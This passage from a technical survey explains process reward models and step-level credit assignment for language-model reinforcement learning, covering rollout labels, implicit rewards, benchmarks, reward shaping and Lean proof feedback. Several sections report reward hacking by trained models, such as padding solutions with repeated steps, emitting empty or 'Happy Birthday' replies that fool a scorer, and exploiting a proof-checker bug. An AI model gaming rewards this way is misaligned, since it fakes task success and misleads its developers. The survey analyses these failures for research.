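Â_t = V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t).

Every token in the step gets this advantage. Jia and colleagues proved that advantages are suitable step rewards for improving a policy, so it doesn't matter here that the estimate ignores validity.

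VinePPO replaces the value network of ordinary PPO. To test that network, the researchers estimated the true value of each step from 256 continuations. For most of training, the network was barely better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps, and its errors were larger toward the end of a solution. The researchers suspect that the network can rely on memory for early steps because they closely resemble the training data, while later steps vary more. Emadi cites VinePPO for the claim that the network's predictions are nearly constant at early steps, but even if they are, the largest measured errors come at late steps.

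Sampling made each training iteration up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. Even so, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy about 1.5 and 3 times faster overall, respectively. These models wrote fairly short solutions. Sampling nine continuations from every step of a 200-step chain of thought would generate as much text as 900 complete solutions, since each continuation would be half the full length on average.

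### Splitting an outcome score

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid this cost by training only on final verdicts. They start with two copies of a language model. One copy, π_ref, stays fixed. The other, π_φ, learns to score a whole solution y by

r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)],

where β is a constant. Training with one of their losses pushes σ(r(y)) toward 1 for solutions with correct answers and toward 0 for the rest. The logarithm again splits into one term per token:

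r(y) = Σ_i β log [π_φ(y_i | y_{<i}) / π_ref(y_i | y_{<i})].

The implicit reward for a step is the part of the sum that comes from its tokens. Suppose π_ref gives the wrong "2" in step 3 a probability of 0.4, and training has lowered this to 0.1 in π_φ. With the β of 0.05 that the researchers used, the token contributes 0.05 · log(0.1/0.4) ≈ −0.07. The formula resembles the advantage in on-policy distillation, but here the scoring model was trained on whether final answers were correct.

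The running total q_t, up to the end of step t, also has a meaning of its own. By definition, e^{r(y)/β} = π_φ(y)/π_ref(y). Average this ratio over all continuations z that π_ref might write after the partial solution y_{≤t}:

Σ_z π_ref(z | y_{≤t}) · [π_φ(y_{≤t}) π_φ(z | y_{≤t})] / [π_ref(y_{≤t}) π_ref(z | y_{≤t})] = π_φ(y_{≤t}) / π_ref(y_{≤t}).

The factors π_ref(z | y_{≤t}) cancel, and the probabilities π_φ(z | y_{≤t}) sum to 1. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

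q_t = β log E[e^{r(y)/β}],

where E is the average over continuations from π_ref. So q_t estimates the final score from the current point, and the step reward q_t − q_{t−1} is the change in that estimate.

Yuan and colleagues prove that q_t always lies between the average of the final scores (corresponding to the soft label) and their maximum (corresponding to the hard label). A small β brings it close to the maximum. At β = 0.05, q_t would be 0.99 if six of eight continuations scored 1 and the rest 0, and it would still be 0.90 if only one scored 1. A wrong step that the model can sometimes repair would therefore lose little value.

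This derivation holds for any two language models, even if π_φ has learned nothing, so it doesn't show that the step rewards are accurate. Training constrains only their sum over a whole solution.

The researchers trained the implicit PRM on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. It chose better answers than their own version of Math-Shepherd, which needed about 39 times as much computation for data collection and training. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the implicit PRM further.

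PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME derives the process rewards during training from outcome labels alone. The policy generates a group of attempts, and PRIME combines the token-level rewards from π_φ with the outcome labels for the final answers. It subtracts a baseline computed from the other attempts in the group but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

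*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out that PRIME applies only to tasks with pass/fail outcomes. That paper's own method trains on pairs of attempts, so it only requires a record of which one did better. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical result that token-level implicit rewards fit the training data but often generalize poorly. Training the scorer on fresh attempts may reduce this problem, since its training data then stays similar to the text it has to judge.

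### A test for step judges

All of these methods produce scorers that can help choose a good answer, but that doesn't show they can find errors. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests this with 3,400 solutions in which human annotators marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The model being tested must identify that step or indicate that there is none. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

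The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. A judge that approves everything gets every sound solution right but every flawed one wrong, so its F1 is 0. Accuracies of 90% and 60% give an F1 of 72.

The annotations also show how often solutions with correct answers contain a wrong step: 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A scorer trained on outcomes therefore gets more misleading labels as problems get harder.

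When the benchmark appeared, most existing PRMs did poorly on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that they often did worse than both general language models prompted to critique each step and a PRM trained on PRM800K. This made prompting a general model an obvious alternative to the other sources of labels.

### Asking a model

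Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, turn a language model's opinions into a PRM without human labels or an answer key. They insert a "+" after each step up to a supposed first error and a "−" after the error itself. They then read off the probabilities that the model gives these marks. For an error at step j, the score is

S(j) = log p_j⁻ + Σ_{t<j} log p_t⁺.

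If the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 to the five steps of the earlier attempt, the probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.95 · 0.9 · 0.6 ≈ 0.51. The probability of no error is 0.22, and each other step has a probability below 0.1 of being the first error.

The method scores several solutions in one prompt, so the labels assumed for earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. The researchers train a PRM to choose error positions with a high joint score. However, the model can give high scores to labels that are consistent but wrong. The researchers found that the score became misleadingly high when all solutions had the same label, and they added a correction.

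With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the PRM800K solutions without their labels, the method reached an F1 of 58.3 on GSM8K and 39.8 on Omni-MATH. Separate judgments by the same model scored 49.8 and 26.6. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a PRM trained on the human labels.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS), which trains a model to label steps using only outcome labels. The model examines a solution in a chain of thought, labels each step, and judges whether the whole solution is correct. The reward is 1 if the overall judgment is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the entire response, so it reinforces any checking that leads to correct judgments.

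TIPS raised the average F1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model from 60.3 to 85.2 using only 3,200 graded solutions. Writing out the check was essential for a related model without extended reasoning, whose F1 rose by 13.9 points with a chain of thought but by only 0.7 when it had to output labels directly.

The researchers explain the result with a lower bound on the information that the chain of thought Z contains about the true step labels Y:

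I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

Here D is the correct overall verdict, R is what the model represents before it starts to reason, and P_e is the model's error rate. The bound is high if the verdict is hard to guess from R, the model usually gets it right, and the step labels nearly determine it. But D is a single yes-or-no label, so the bound cannot exceed one bit. Locating the first error in a ten-step solution, or finding none, can take up to 3.5 bits. The theorem gives a reason to expect some checking, but the evidence that this checking finds the right step comes from the experiments.

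The method can fail. In one of those experiments, an older Qwen model kept improving at overall verdicts while its F1 peaked early and then fell, apparently because it had learned to recognize bad solutions without finding the errors.

DM-PRM requires no training of the judge at all. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) query Jev 1.13, a closed commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. For each action an agent takes, they ask whether it made progress toward completing the task. They standardize the answer p_k and add it to the usual advantage:

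A_k = A_k^RL + w · (p_k − μ) / max(σ, 0.1).

The mean μ and standard deviation σ cover all steps in the group of attempts, and w sets the weight of the step credit. The step credit gives a signal even when every attempt in a group fails, which happened in 9 of the first 16 groups on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. After 150 iterations with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the success rate in rooms the agent had not seen in training was 92.9%, compared with 63.7% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, it was 72.2%, compared with 59.1% for GRPO. The queries cost less than $20 per run.

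A progress label depends heavily on what it is compared with. Untrained agents on WebShop often buy the wrong product, so purchases got low scores and searches got high ones. When every step was compared with a single average, training taught the agent to browse more and buy less. Comparing each action only with actions of the same type fixed this.

The judge also knows whether the attempt succeeded, so its scores could partly repeat the outcome. But on ALFWorld, the kind of step explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did. The paper's title is too strong for results from two environments and one small policy. The gains were also much smaller when the researchers added the method to algorithms that already assign credit to steps. With GraphGPO, for example, success on WebShop rose by only 2.1 points.

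### Recent scores

The table compares average F1 on ProcessBench. The figure for the unsupervised PRM is the mean of the four scores that Gadetsky and colleagues report, and the other figures in the table come from the TIPS paper.

| Judge | Source of step supervision | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | None, prompted | 87.9 |
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Outcome verdicts and a written check | 85.2 |
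| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None, prompted | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | None, prompted | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None, prompted | 63.8 |
| SCAN, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Rollouts | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human labels | 56.5 |
| Unsupervised PRM, Qwen2.5-14B | A model's own probabilities | 48.4 |
| Implicit PRM, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Outcome verdicts | 41.5 |
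| EurusPRM-Stage1, from the PRIME project | Outcome verdicts | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Math-Shepherd labels | Rollouts | 28.9 |

The judges differ in size, base model and training data, so the ranking isn't a controlled test of label sources. The three Qwen3-4B-Instruct entries are closer to a controlled test because they share a base model. That model was worse at finding errors after training on rollout labels or implicit rewards than when it was simply asked to find them. Results for the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models also suggest that models learn to locate errors better from human labels than from plain rollout labels. The table omits the strongest models of late 2026, which may well score higher.

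*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* concludes from its own tests that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench, and reports a very low score for a PRM trained on automatically generated labels. TIPS is a strong counterexample to that conclusion, at least for judges that write out their checks.

Finding errors and choosing answers are also different skills. TIPS training raised judges' F1 for finding errors by about 25 points, but when Fan, Cong and colleagues had judges pick one of eight solutions, it raised average accuracy only from 72.8% to 73.3%. In a similar test by Gadetsky and colleagues, all ten PRMs scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this kind of test barely distinguishes good judges from poor ones.

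Judging agents is harder than judging mathematics because an agent may fail by never taking a necessary action or by gathering too little evidence, in which case no single step is clearly wrong. AgentProcessBench, a successor benchmark for agents that use tools, tests whether a model can find the first faulty response in a conversation with several turns. TIPS raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 reasoning model from 43.7% to 49.1%.

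### Cost, meaning and the changing policy

| Source | What a good label means | Main cost | Effect of a change in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The step is correct and reasonable | Expert time for every solution | Labels stay true, but new solutions may look different |
| Rollouts | The model can still succeed, or often does | About 80 continuations for a ten-step solution | Labels go out of date |
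| Implicit rewards | The step raises the predicted final score | Training and running a second model | The scorer needs new attempts and verdicts |
| A model's judgment | The step is valid or makes progress, in the judge's opinion | Queries, or a short training run | Labels keep their meaning, but the judge may be out of its depth |

Dependence on the policy matters most for rollouts. Suppose further training teaches the model in the earlier example to check every answer before finishing. All eight continuations from the false equation might then succeed, raising the equation's soft label from 0.75 to 1 even though the step hasn't changed. VinePPO handles this by sampling new continuations from the current model at each iteration, while a stored dataset like Math-Shepherd's keeps the success rates of the model that completed the solutions.

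The new label is right for a developer who only wants correct answers, because the slip no longer does any harm. But it was wrong from the start for a developer who wants every line of a solution to be true, and only a human or a model that judges validity could have provided the label they need.

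## Does rewarding steps produce better models?

Developers can use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, or they can train a model on its scores. A PRM that chooses well can still fail badly as a training reward. *Stop Summation* provides an example with a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on OpenAI's human step labels. When this PRM chose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, 62.6% of its choices were correct, compared with 57.4% for majority vote. *Stop Summation* then trained a model to maximize the sum of the PRM's step scores. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five math benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

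Choosing among a model's solutions by score doesn't change what the model produces, so an overrated solution does harm only if it happens to be among the candidates. Training on the scores makes the model produce overrated solutions more often, so solutions that benefit from even a rare scoring mistake can become most of its output.

### How models exploit step scores

Fluent reasoning can score well even when it is wrong. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a model that had to maximize (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The correct maximum is (1 + √5)/4 ≈ 0.81. The model treated all four numbers as equal and got 3/4, but its orderly derivation received a PRM score of 0.736, above the average of 0.643 for wrong solutions to that problem.

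A model can also earn more reward by adding steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models trained with a PRM learned to repeat unnecessary steps. If a harmless step scores 0.9, restating the problem ten times adds 9 points, while a correct final answer typically adds 1.

In *Stop Summation*, the PRM gave planning steps higher scores than attempts at a solution, so the model trained on summed scores learned to plan without solving anything. With a different baseline, a model learned to put its entire answer into one very long step. In other runs, the model ended up giving replies like "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or empty responses. The PRM scored each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed.

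Another problem is that the PRM usually stays fixed while the model's solutions drift away from the PRM's training data. Fan and colleagues note that trained PRMs do worse than prompted language models on such solutions.

*VeriGate* tested whether high scores carry over from one PRM to another. A model trained directly on a Qwen PRM's scores averaged 0.51 on that PRM but only 0.03 on Math-Shepherd's. A model trained with the paper's own method averaged 0.20 on the Qwen PRM and 0.14 on Math-Shepherd's. Both models solved fewer than 2% of the problems, so the first model's high score came from matching what the Qwen PRM scores highly rather than from better answers. Wrong solutions with high PRM scores also tended to have more words and steps than those with low scores.

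### Sums, products and minimums

Even perfect step labels can produce a bad reward if training adds them up. In Emadi's example of 100 steps that are each 99% reliable, the expected sum is 99, but only 37% of the solutions are valid at every step.

The sum can therefore favor the worse of two solvers. Suppose another solver gets all 100 steps right 90% of the time and only 50 steps right otherwise. Its expected sum is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95, so training on the sum would favor the first solver.

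Averaging the step scores removes the direct reward for length, but it lets a model dilute its errors. If four steps score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the average is 0.74. Adding 15 trivial steps that each score 0.9 raises the average to 0.86 without fixing the low-scoring step. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method that combines such an average with a reward for the final answer.

The product of the labels avoids both problems, but it is hard to learn from. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the expected sum over H steps is Hp and the expected product is p^H. Their derivatives with respect to p are H and Hp^(H−1). With p = 0.95 and H = 100, the derivative of the product is only 0.6% of the derivative of the sum. Successes are again sparse, because the solver produces a fully valid solution only 0.6% of the time, and 91% of groups of 16 attempts would contain none.

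Emadi proposes to begin with the sum and gradually shift toward the product:

J_λ = (1 − λ) · J_sum + λ · J_product.

The weight λ starts near 0 and rises as the steps become more reliable. The paper's experiments don't test this schedule.

They do include an illustration with 50 chains of reasoning on GSM8K problems. In eight of them (16%), an automated check rated at least 80% of the steps correct although the final answer was wrong. The check tested only whether the intermediate calculations were numerically consistent, so it missed mistakes in setting up the problem or reading off the answer. Six of the eight chains had every step rated correct, so the product of their step ratings would also have been 1. Those six show the limits of the check, and only the other two illustrate the difference between sums and products.

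*Stop Summation* proposes a method called PURE, which uses the minimum step score instead. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. Suppose a PRM scores the five steps of the earlier algebra attempt 0.9, 0.8, −0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Adding up the scores from step 3 onward gives 0.4, so the false equation in step 3 gets positive credit before any baseline is subtracted. PURE gives −0.7 to steps 1, 2 and 3 and zero to steps 4 and 5, which penalizes the error but also the two correct steps before it.

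Taking the minimum kept training stable for more than 200 steps, but it didn't stop reward hacking. With the PRM as the only reward, PURE's scores kept rising after training step 270 while the number of correct answers fell sharply. Reward hacking occurred in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone. Adding answer keys for a tenth of the problems prevented it in the main runs.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

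Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add step rewards without changing which policy is best. They start with a potential Φ(s), a number that can express how promising a state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Language model training often sets γ to 1. The extra rewards over a whole solution then add up to

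[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_{H−1})] = Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀).

All the intermediate potentials cancel. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that, for tasks of finite length, the potential must also be zero at every final state. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every attempt at a given problem.

The table applies this to the faulty algebra attempt and a correct one, with made-up potentials that start at 0.5.

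| Step | Potential after the step, faulty attempt | Added reward | Potential after the step, correct attempt | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | +0.2 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Total | | −0.5 | | −0.5 |

The false equation receives an immediate penalty, but the added rewards total −0.5 for both attempts, so the final reward of 0 or 1 still determines which is better. The same cancellation happens partway through a solution, where the added rewards from state s onward total −Φ(s) whatever the model does next. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) expresses this as Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s), where Q and Q′ are the values, before and after shaping, of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. Shaping subtracts the same amount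 from the value of every action in a state, so the best action doesn't change.

Ordinary PRM scores do not have this form. If each step earns its own score, the scores do not cancel, and the total depends on the number of steps. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that repeated bonuses can favor longer attempts or delay their end. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any reward that is not a difference of potentials may make a worse policy optimal.

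A PRM score can still serve as a potential if each step's reward is the change in the score. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* takes a similar approach with its Delta mechanism, which subtracts the scores of adjacent steps so that repetition no longer accumulates reward. The paper also tests a Clip mechanism, which caps high scores.

The method in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) does not meet the condition on final states. It uses a learned score for reasoning quality as the potential, and the differences in this score between steps add up to the finished response's score. This removes the reward for padding, but two equally correct responses can still get different totals. That changes which policy is best, although the paper presents the method as leaving it unchanged.

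Sources give different but compatible advice on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a proof that it may, provided the rewards keep a particular structure, which excludes arbitrary bonuses that vary over time. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the model.

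Shaping also helps less than the theorem may suggest. GRPO normally gives a whole attempt one advantage, so if the shaping rewards add up to the same total for every attempt, subtracting the group's mean would remove them. Shaping can help only if training assigns credit to each step separately. The potential then works like a baseline and reduces noise. If Φ(s) is the true probability of success from s, the change in Φ over a step is the advantage that VinePPO estimates by sampling continuations.

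Leaving the best policy unchanged is also the wrong goal for a developer who wants valid reasoning. A solution with two canceling errors reaches x = 5, just as a correct one does, and shaping leaves them equally good. To favor the correct derivation, the developer needs a reward that changes the best policy.

### Centering scores within wrong answers

Recent methods keep the verifier's judgment of the final answer and limit what step scores can add. PROGRS, the method of Rezaei Ravari and colleagues, combines the step scores of each attempt into one process score S. It also lowers S if the step scores fluctuate sharply within windows of three steps. The advantage is then

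A = A_outcome + λS̃,

where λ is a fixed weight. For a correct attempt, S̃ = S. For a wrong attempt, S̃ is S minus the average score of the wrong attempts in the group. The maximization example therefore gets 0.736 − 0.643 = 0.093 instead of the full 0.736. Wrong attempts can still rank above one another, but they receive no bonus on average.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard MATH problems and compared PROGRS with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that uses only outcomes. PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500 with eight attempts per problem, while DAPO reached 69.7% with 16. Over six benchmarks, PROGRS averaged 35.6% and DAPO averaged 31.5%. Without centering, PROGRS's average fell to 32.2%.

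PROGRS centers scores by subtracting only from wrong attempts, so centering can change the expected update. The paper argues that it reduces noise without changing the expected update, which would be true if the method subtracted the same number from every attempt. A PRM that gave every solution the same score would still produce a bonus for correct attempts and none for wrong ones. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger reward for correct answers instead of information about steps. In a comparison with four attempts per problem, centering the scores of all attempts together gave 63.8% on MATH-500, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS, which fits this explanation. The paper doesn't report a control with constant scores, which would settle the question.

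The advantage disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter model. PROGRS did better than the stronger DAPO baseline on three benchmarks and worse on the other three. It averaged 42.1%, and the baseline averaged 42.6%. The PRM had 7 billion parameters in both experiments. It may help a much smaller model more than a model of its own size, but the experiments don't isolate this effect.

### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

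*VeriGate* restricts the PRM further. It uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both correct and wrong answers, and switches to the PRM only when every attempt in the group fails. Before training, every attempt by the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed on 45.6% of MATH problems, and the share was still 39.9% after one pass through the data.

In these groups, each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores:

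c_j = r_j + r_{j+1} + … + r_S,

where S is now the number of steps. *VeriGate* subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. The paper proves that adding the same number to every c_j doesn't change the resulting advantages, and presents this as protection against reward hacking.

The protection doesn't cover a constant added to each step score. If a PRM rates every step 0.1 too high, c_j rises by 0.1 for each remaining step, so early steps and longer solutions gain the most. Padding a solution can still be advantageous, but only when no attempt succeeds.

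Removing VeriGate's gate lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 27.8% to 21.7%, below the 24.8% it reached with GRPO. Training on the PRM's combined score alone gave 10.0%. Adding the verifier's reward to every step score without a gate, with various weights, brought no consistent improvement.

The abstract reports improvements of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These figures average the relative gains on each benchmark, so gains from low starting scores count heavily. On one benchmark, an increase from 6.67% to 10% counts as a 50% gain. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 points for the smaller model and 1.6 points for the larger one. Dr. GRPO, a variant that corrects biases in GRPO, averaged 26.6% with the smaller model, 1.2 points below VeriGate.

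### Testing a step before rewarding it

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, don't use a judge's score as a reward at all. Their method, ProVer, works on groups in which some attempts succeed but fewer than half do. It has these stages:

- A language model compares a successful attempt with the failed ones and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may explain the difference.
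- The agent being trained restarts eight times from just before the segment and eight times from just after it.
- If the success rate is higher after the segment, the difference is added to the advantage of every token in the segment.

For example, if two of eight continuations succeed from before the segment and six of eight succeed from after it, the segment's tokens get a bonus of 0.5. A persuasive but mistaken proposal wastes some computation, but it earns a reward only if the continuations happen to support it.

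Even if the true success rate is 50% at both points, chance makes the measured difference positive about 40% of the time. ProVer ignores negative differences, so a segment with no effect would receive an average bonus of about 0.1. This is small compared with the successful attempt's ordinary advantage, which is always above 0.5 in these groups.

Jung and colleagues tested ProVer on simulated household tasks, a simulated shopping site and questions that require searching for evidence. A 2-billion-parameter model trained with ProVer had an average success rate of 59.4%, compared with 54.1% when trained with GRPO. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 64.4% and 60.1%. Giving GRPO as many extra attempts as ProVer used did not help. The smaller model then averaged 53.6% and the larger one 59.8%.

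The gains depended on how the segments were chosen. With randomly chosen segments and the same tests, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.7%, slightly below GRPO. On the search task, only 19.5% of the random segments had a positive measured effect, compared with 58.5% to 72.4% of those proposed by language models. Using the same language model to score actions directly, as the earlier method CriticSearch does, gave 62.3%. So the 4-billion-parameter model benefited both from a judge that located important decisions and from tests of the judge's proposals.

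### How much do step rewards add?

The table compares average scores with those of outcome-only baselines. Each average gives equal weight to every benchmark in the paper. In the *Stop Summation* rows, PURE used a PRM and answer keys for a tenth of the problems, while its baseline used answer keys for all of them.

| Method | Trained model | Outcome-only baseline | Baseline average | Average with step rewards | Difference |
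|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stop Summation* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Final answers | 40.6% | 43.3% | +2.7 |
| *Stop Summation* | Qwen2.5-7B | Final answers | 43.8% | 47.6% | +3.8 |
| *Stop Summation* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Final answers | 48.3% | 53.3% | +5.0 |
| PROGRS | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DAPO, 16 attempts | 31.5% | 35.6% | +4.1 |
| PROGRS | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Stronger DAPO run | 42.6% | 42.1% | −0.5 |
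| *VeriGate* | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Dr. GRPO | 26.6% | 27.8% | +1.2 |
| *VeriGate* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 42.0% | 43.6% | +1.6 |
| ProVer | Qwen3.5-2B | GRPO | 54.1% | 59.4% | +5.4 |
| ProVer | Qwen3.5-4B | GRPO | 60.1% | 64.4% | +4.3 |

Some of the larger differences are fragile. The 5-point gain in *Stop Summation* comes mostly from one contest benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 0.6 points. The paper also reports results from each run's best saved checkpoint, which may come from before any reward hacking began. For ProVer, the reported spread covers three evaluation runs, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

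Gains of this size don't necessarily require step rewards. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) kept the outcome reward but gave larger updates to tokens that had more influence on the final answer, as measured by the model's own gradients. Across five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, average accuracy was 3.6 points higher than with GRPO. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) questions whether GRPO needs added step rewards, because GRPO already contains a step-level signal. Its modified GRPO, which also had no separate PRM, did better than standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons.

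Results from agents also suggest that credit for steps should depend on whether the whole task succeeds, as *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* recommends. In that paper, using the raw step penalties of a visual puzzle game brought little improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper also found that rewarding single tokens worked less well than rewarding steps.

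The evidence supports gains of about 1 to 5 points for models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. At 7 billion parameters, the results range from no gain to a few points. None of these experiments trained a larger model, so they provide little evidence on whether step rewards would help the strongest models of late 2026.

Step rewards may have a clearer benefit in speed. In *Stop Summation*, runs with a PRM needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of the run rewarded only for final answers. But fewer training steps don't always mean less computation, since a PRM has to process every solution. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues acknowledge that their efficiency comparison doesn't fully count this extra computation. Jung and colleagues found that, for the 4-billion-parameter model, each training step took 10% longer with ProVer than with GRPO on the household tasks and 62% longer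 on the search task.

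## What can a proof assistant report besides success or failure?

The step rewards discussed so far mostly came from learned scorers. A proof assistant can check steps exactly, and it also shows how each tactic changes the proof state.

### A short proof, one tactic at a time

The proof below uses the two equations from the earlier example to show that x = 5 and y = 3.

```lean
example (x y : ℝ) (h1 : x - y = 2) (h2 : 3 * x + y = 18) : x = 5 ∧ y = 3 := by
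  have hy : y = 3 := by linarith only [h1, h2]
  constructor
  · linarith only [h1, hy]
  · exact hy
```

It starts with one open goal, x = 5 ∧ y = 3, where ∧ means "and". The table shows what remains after each line.

| Line | Effect | Open goals afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 2, `have` | Proves y = 3 and stores it as `hy` | x = 5 ∧ y = 3 |
| 3, `constructor` | Splits the goal in two | x = 5 and y = 3, separately |
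| 4, `linarith` | Derives x = 5 from `h1` and `hy` | y = 3 |
| 5, `exact` | Closes the goal with a fact that matches it | None |

The dots on lines 4 and 5 each open a block that must close one goal. *ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) describes such a proof as a graph of proof states connected by tactics, in which a goal closes once all its subgoals have closed. Lean accepts a tactic if proving the goals it leaves would be enough to prove the goal it was applied to.

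While the tactics run, Lean builds a proof term, a complete formal record of the argument. The kernel, a small trusted program, then checks this term against the rules of Lean's logic. A bug in `linarith` should therefore not let a false theorem through, because the kernel would reject the term.

Lean can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof, short enough to fit in a screenshot, that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, which affected all earlier stable versions. A model in training could find such a bug by chance and earn rewards for exploiting it, so a second, independent checker is a sensible precaution.

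Now suppose a model writes `linarith only [hy]` on line 4 and leaves out `h1`. The value of y alone doesn't determine x, so the tactic fails. Lean reports the error, inserts a placeholder for the missing proof, and goes on to line 5, which succeeds. The proof as a whole fails, but Lean's output contains several kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | In the failed attempt | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
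| Verdict on the whole proof | Fail | Where the problem is |
| Validity of each tactic | Only the `linarith` on line 4 fails | Whether the valid tactics are useful |
| Position of the first error | Line 4 | Whether later lines depend on it |
| Goals | y = 3 closed, x = 5 not | How hard the remaining goal is |
| Error text | `linarith` found no contradiction | That adding `h1` would fix it |
| Lemmas proved on the way | y = 3 | Whether the proof needs them |

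The number of open goals is a poor measure of progress. In this proof, the correct tactic, `constructor`, raises it from one to two.

### Why training usually keeps only the verdict

The way current provers write proofs is one reason for relying on a pass/fail result. Jana and colleagues distinguish next-tactic provers, which choose each tactic from the current proof state, from whole-proof provers, which write the entire script in one pass. Next-tactic provers get feedback at every step but have to call the proof assistant repeatedly. Whole-proof provers use less compute and call Lean only once the script is finished, so the natural thing to check is whether it passes.

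Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, point out that Lean returns a tree of states and messages, while the model produces a sequence of tokens and learns from numerical rewards. To use this tree for reinforcement learning, someone has to decide how many points a closed goal is worth and which tokens should receive them. GRPO can use a verdict on the whole proof directly, without these decisions.

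A reward based only on whether the proof succeeds is also hard to game. A small reward for every accepted tactic would encourage padding, as summed PRM scores did, because a model could prove 1 = 1 repeatedly and Lean would correctly accept each proof.

Kim and Yun note that earlier systems such as Lean-STaR used Lean to check individual steps, but only while searching for proofs after training. Recent provers that use Lean during training mostly use it to check whole proofs. One exception is the FormL4 project, which, according to Jana and colleagues, trained a model to translate proofs into Lean using the compiler's feedback on each step.

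### Rewards for individual tactics

Kim and Yun turned Lean's reports on individual tactics into rewards. Their method lists the tactics of each attempted proof in the order in which they start and gives each tactic T one of three scores:

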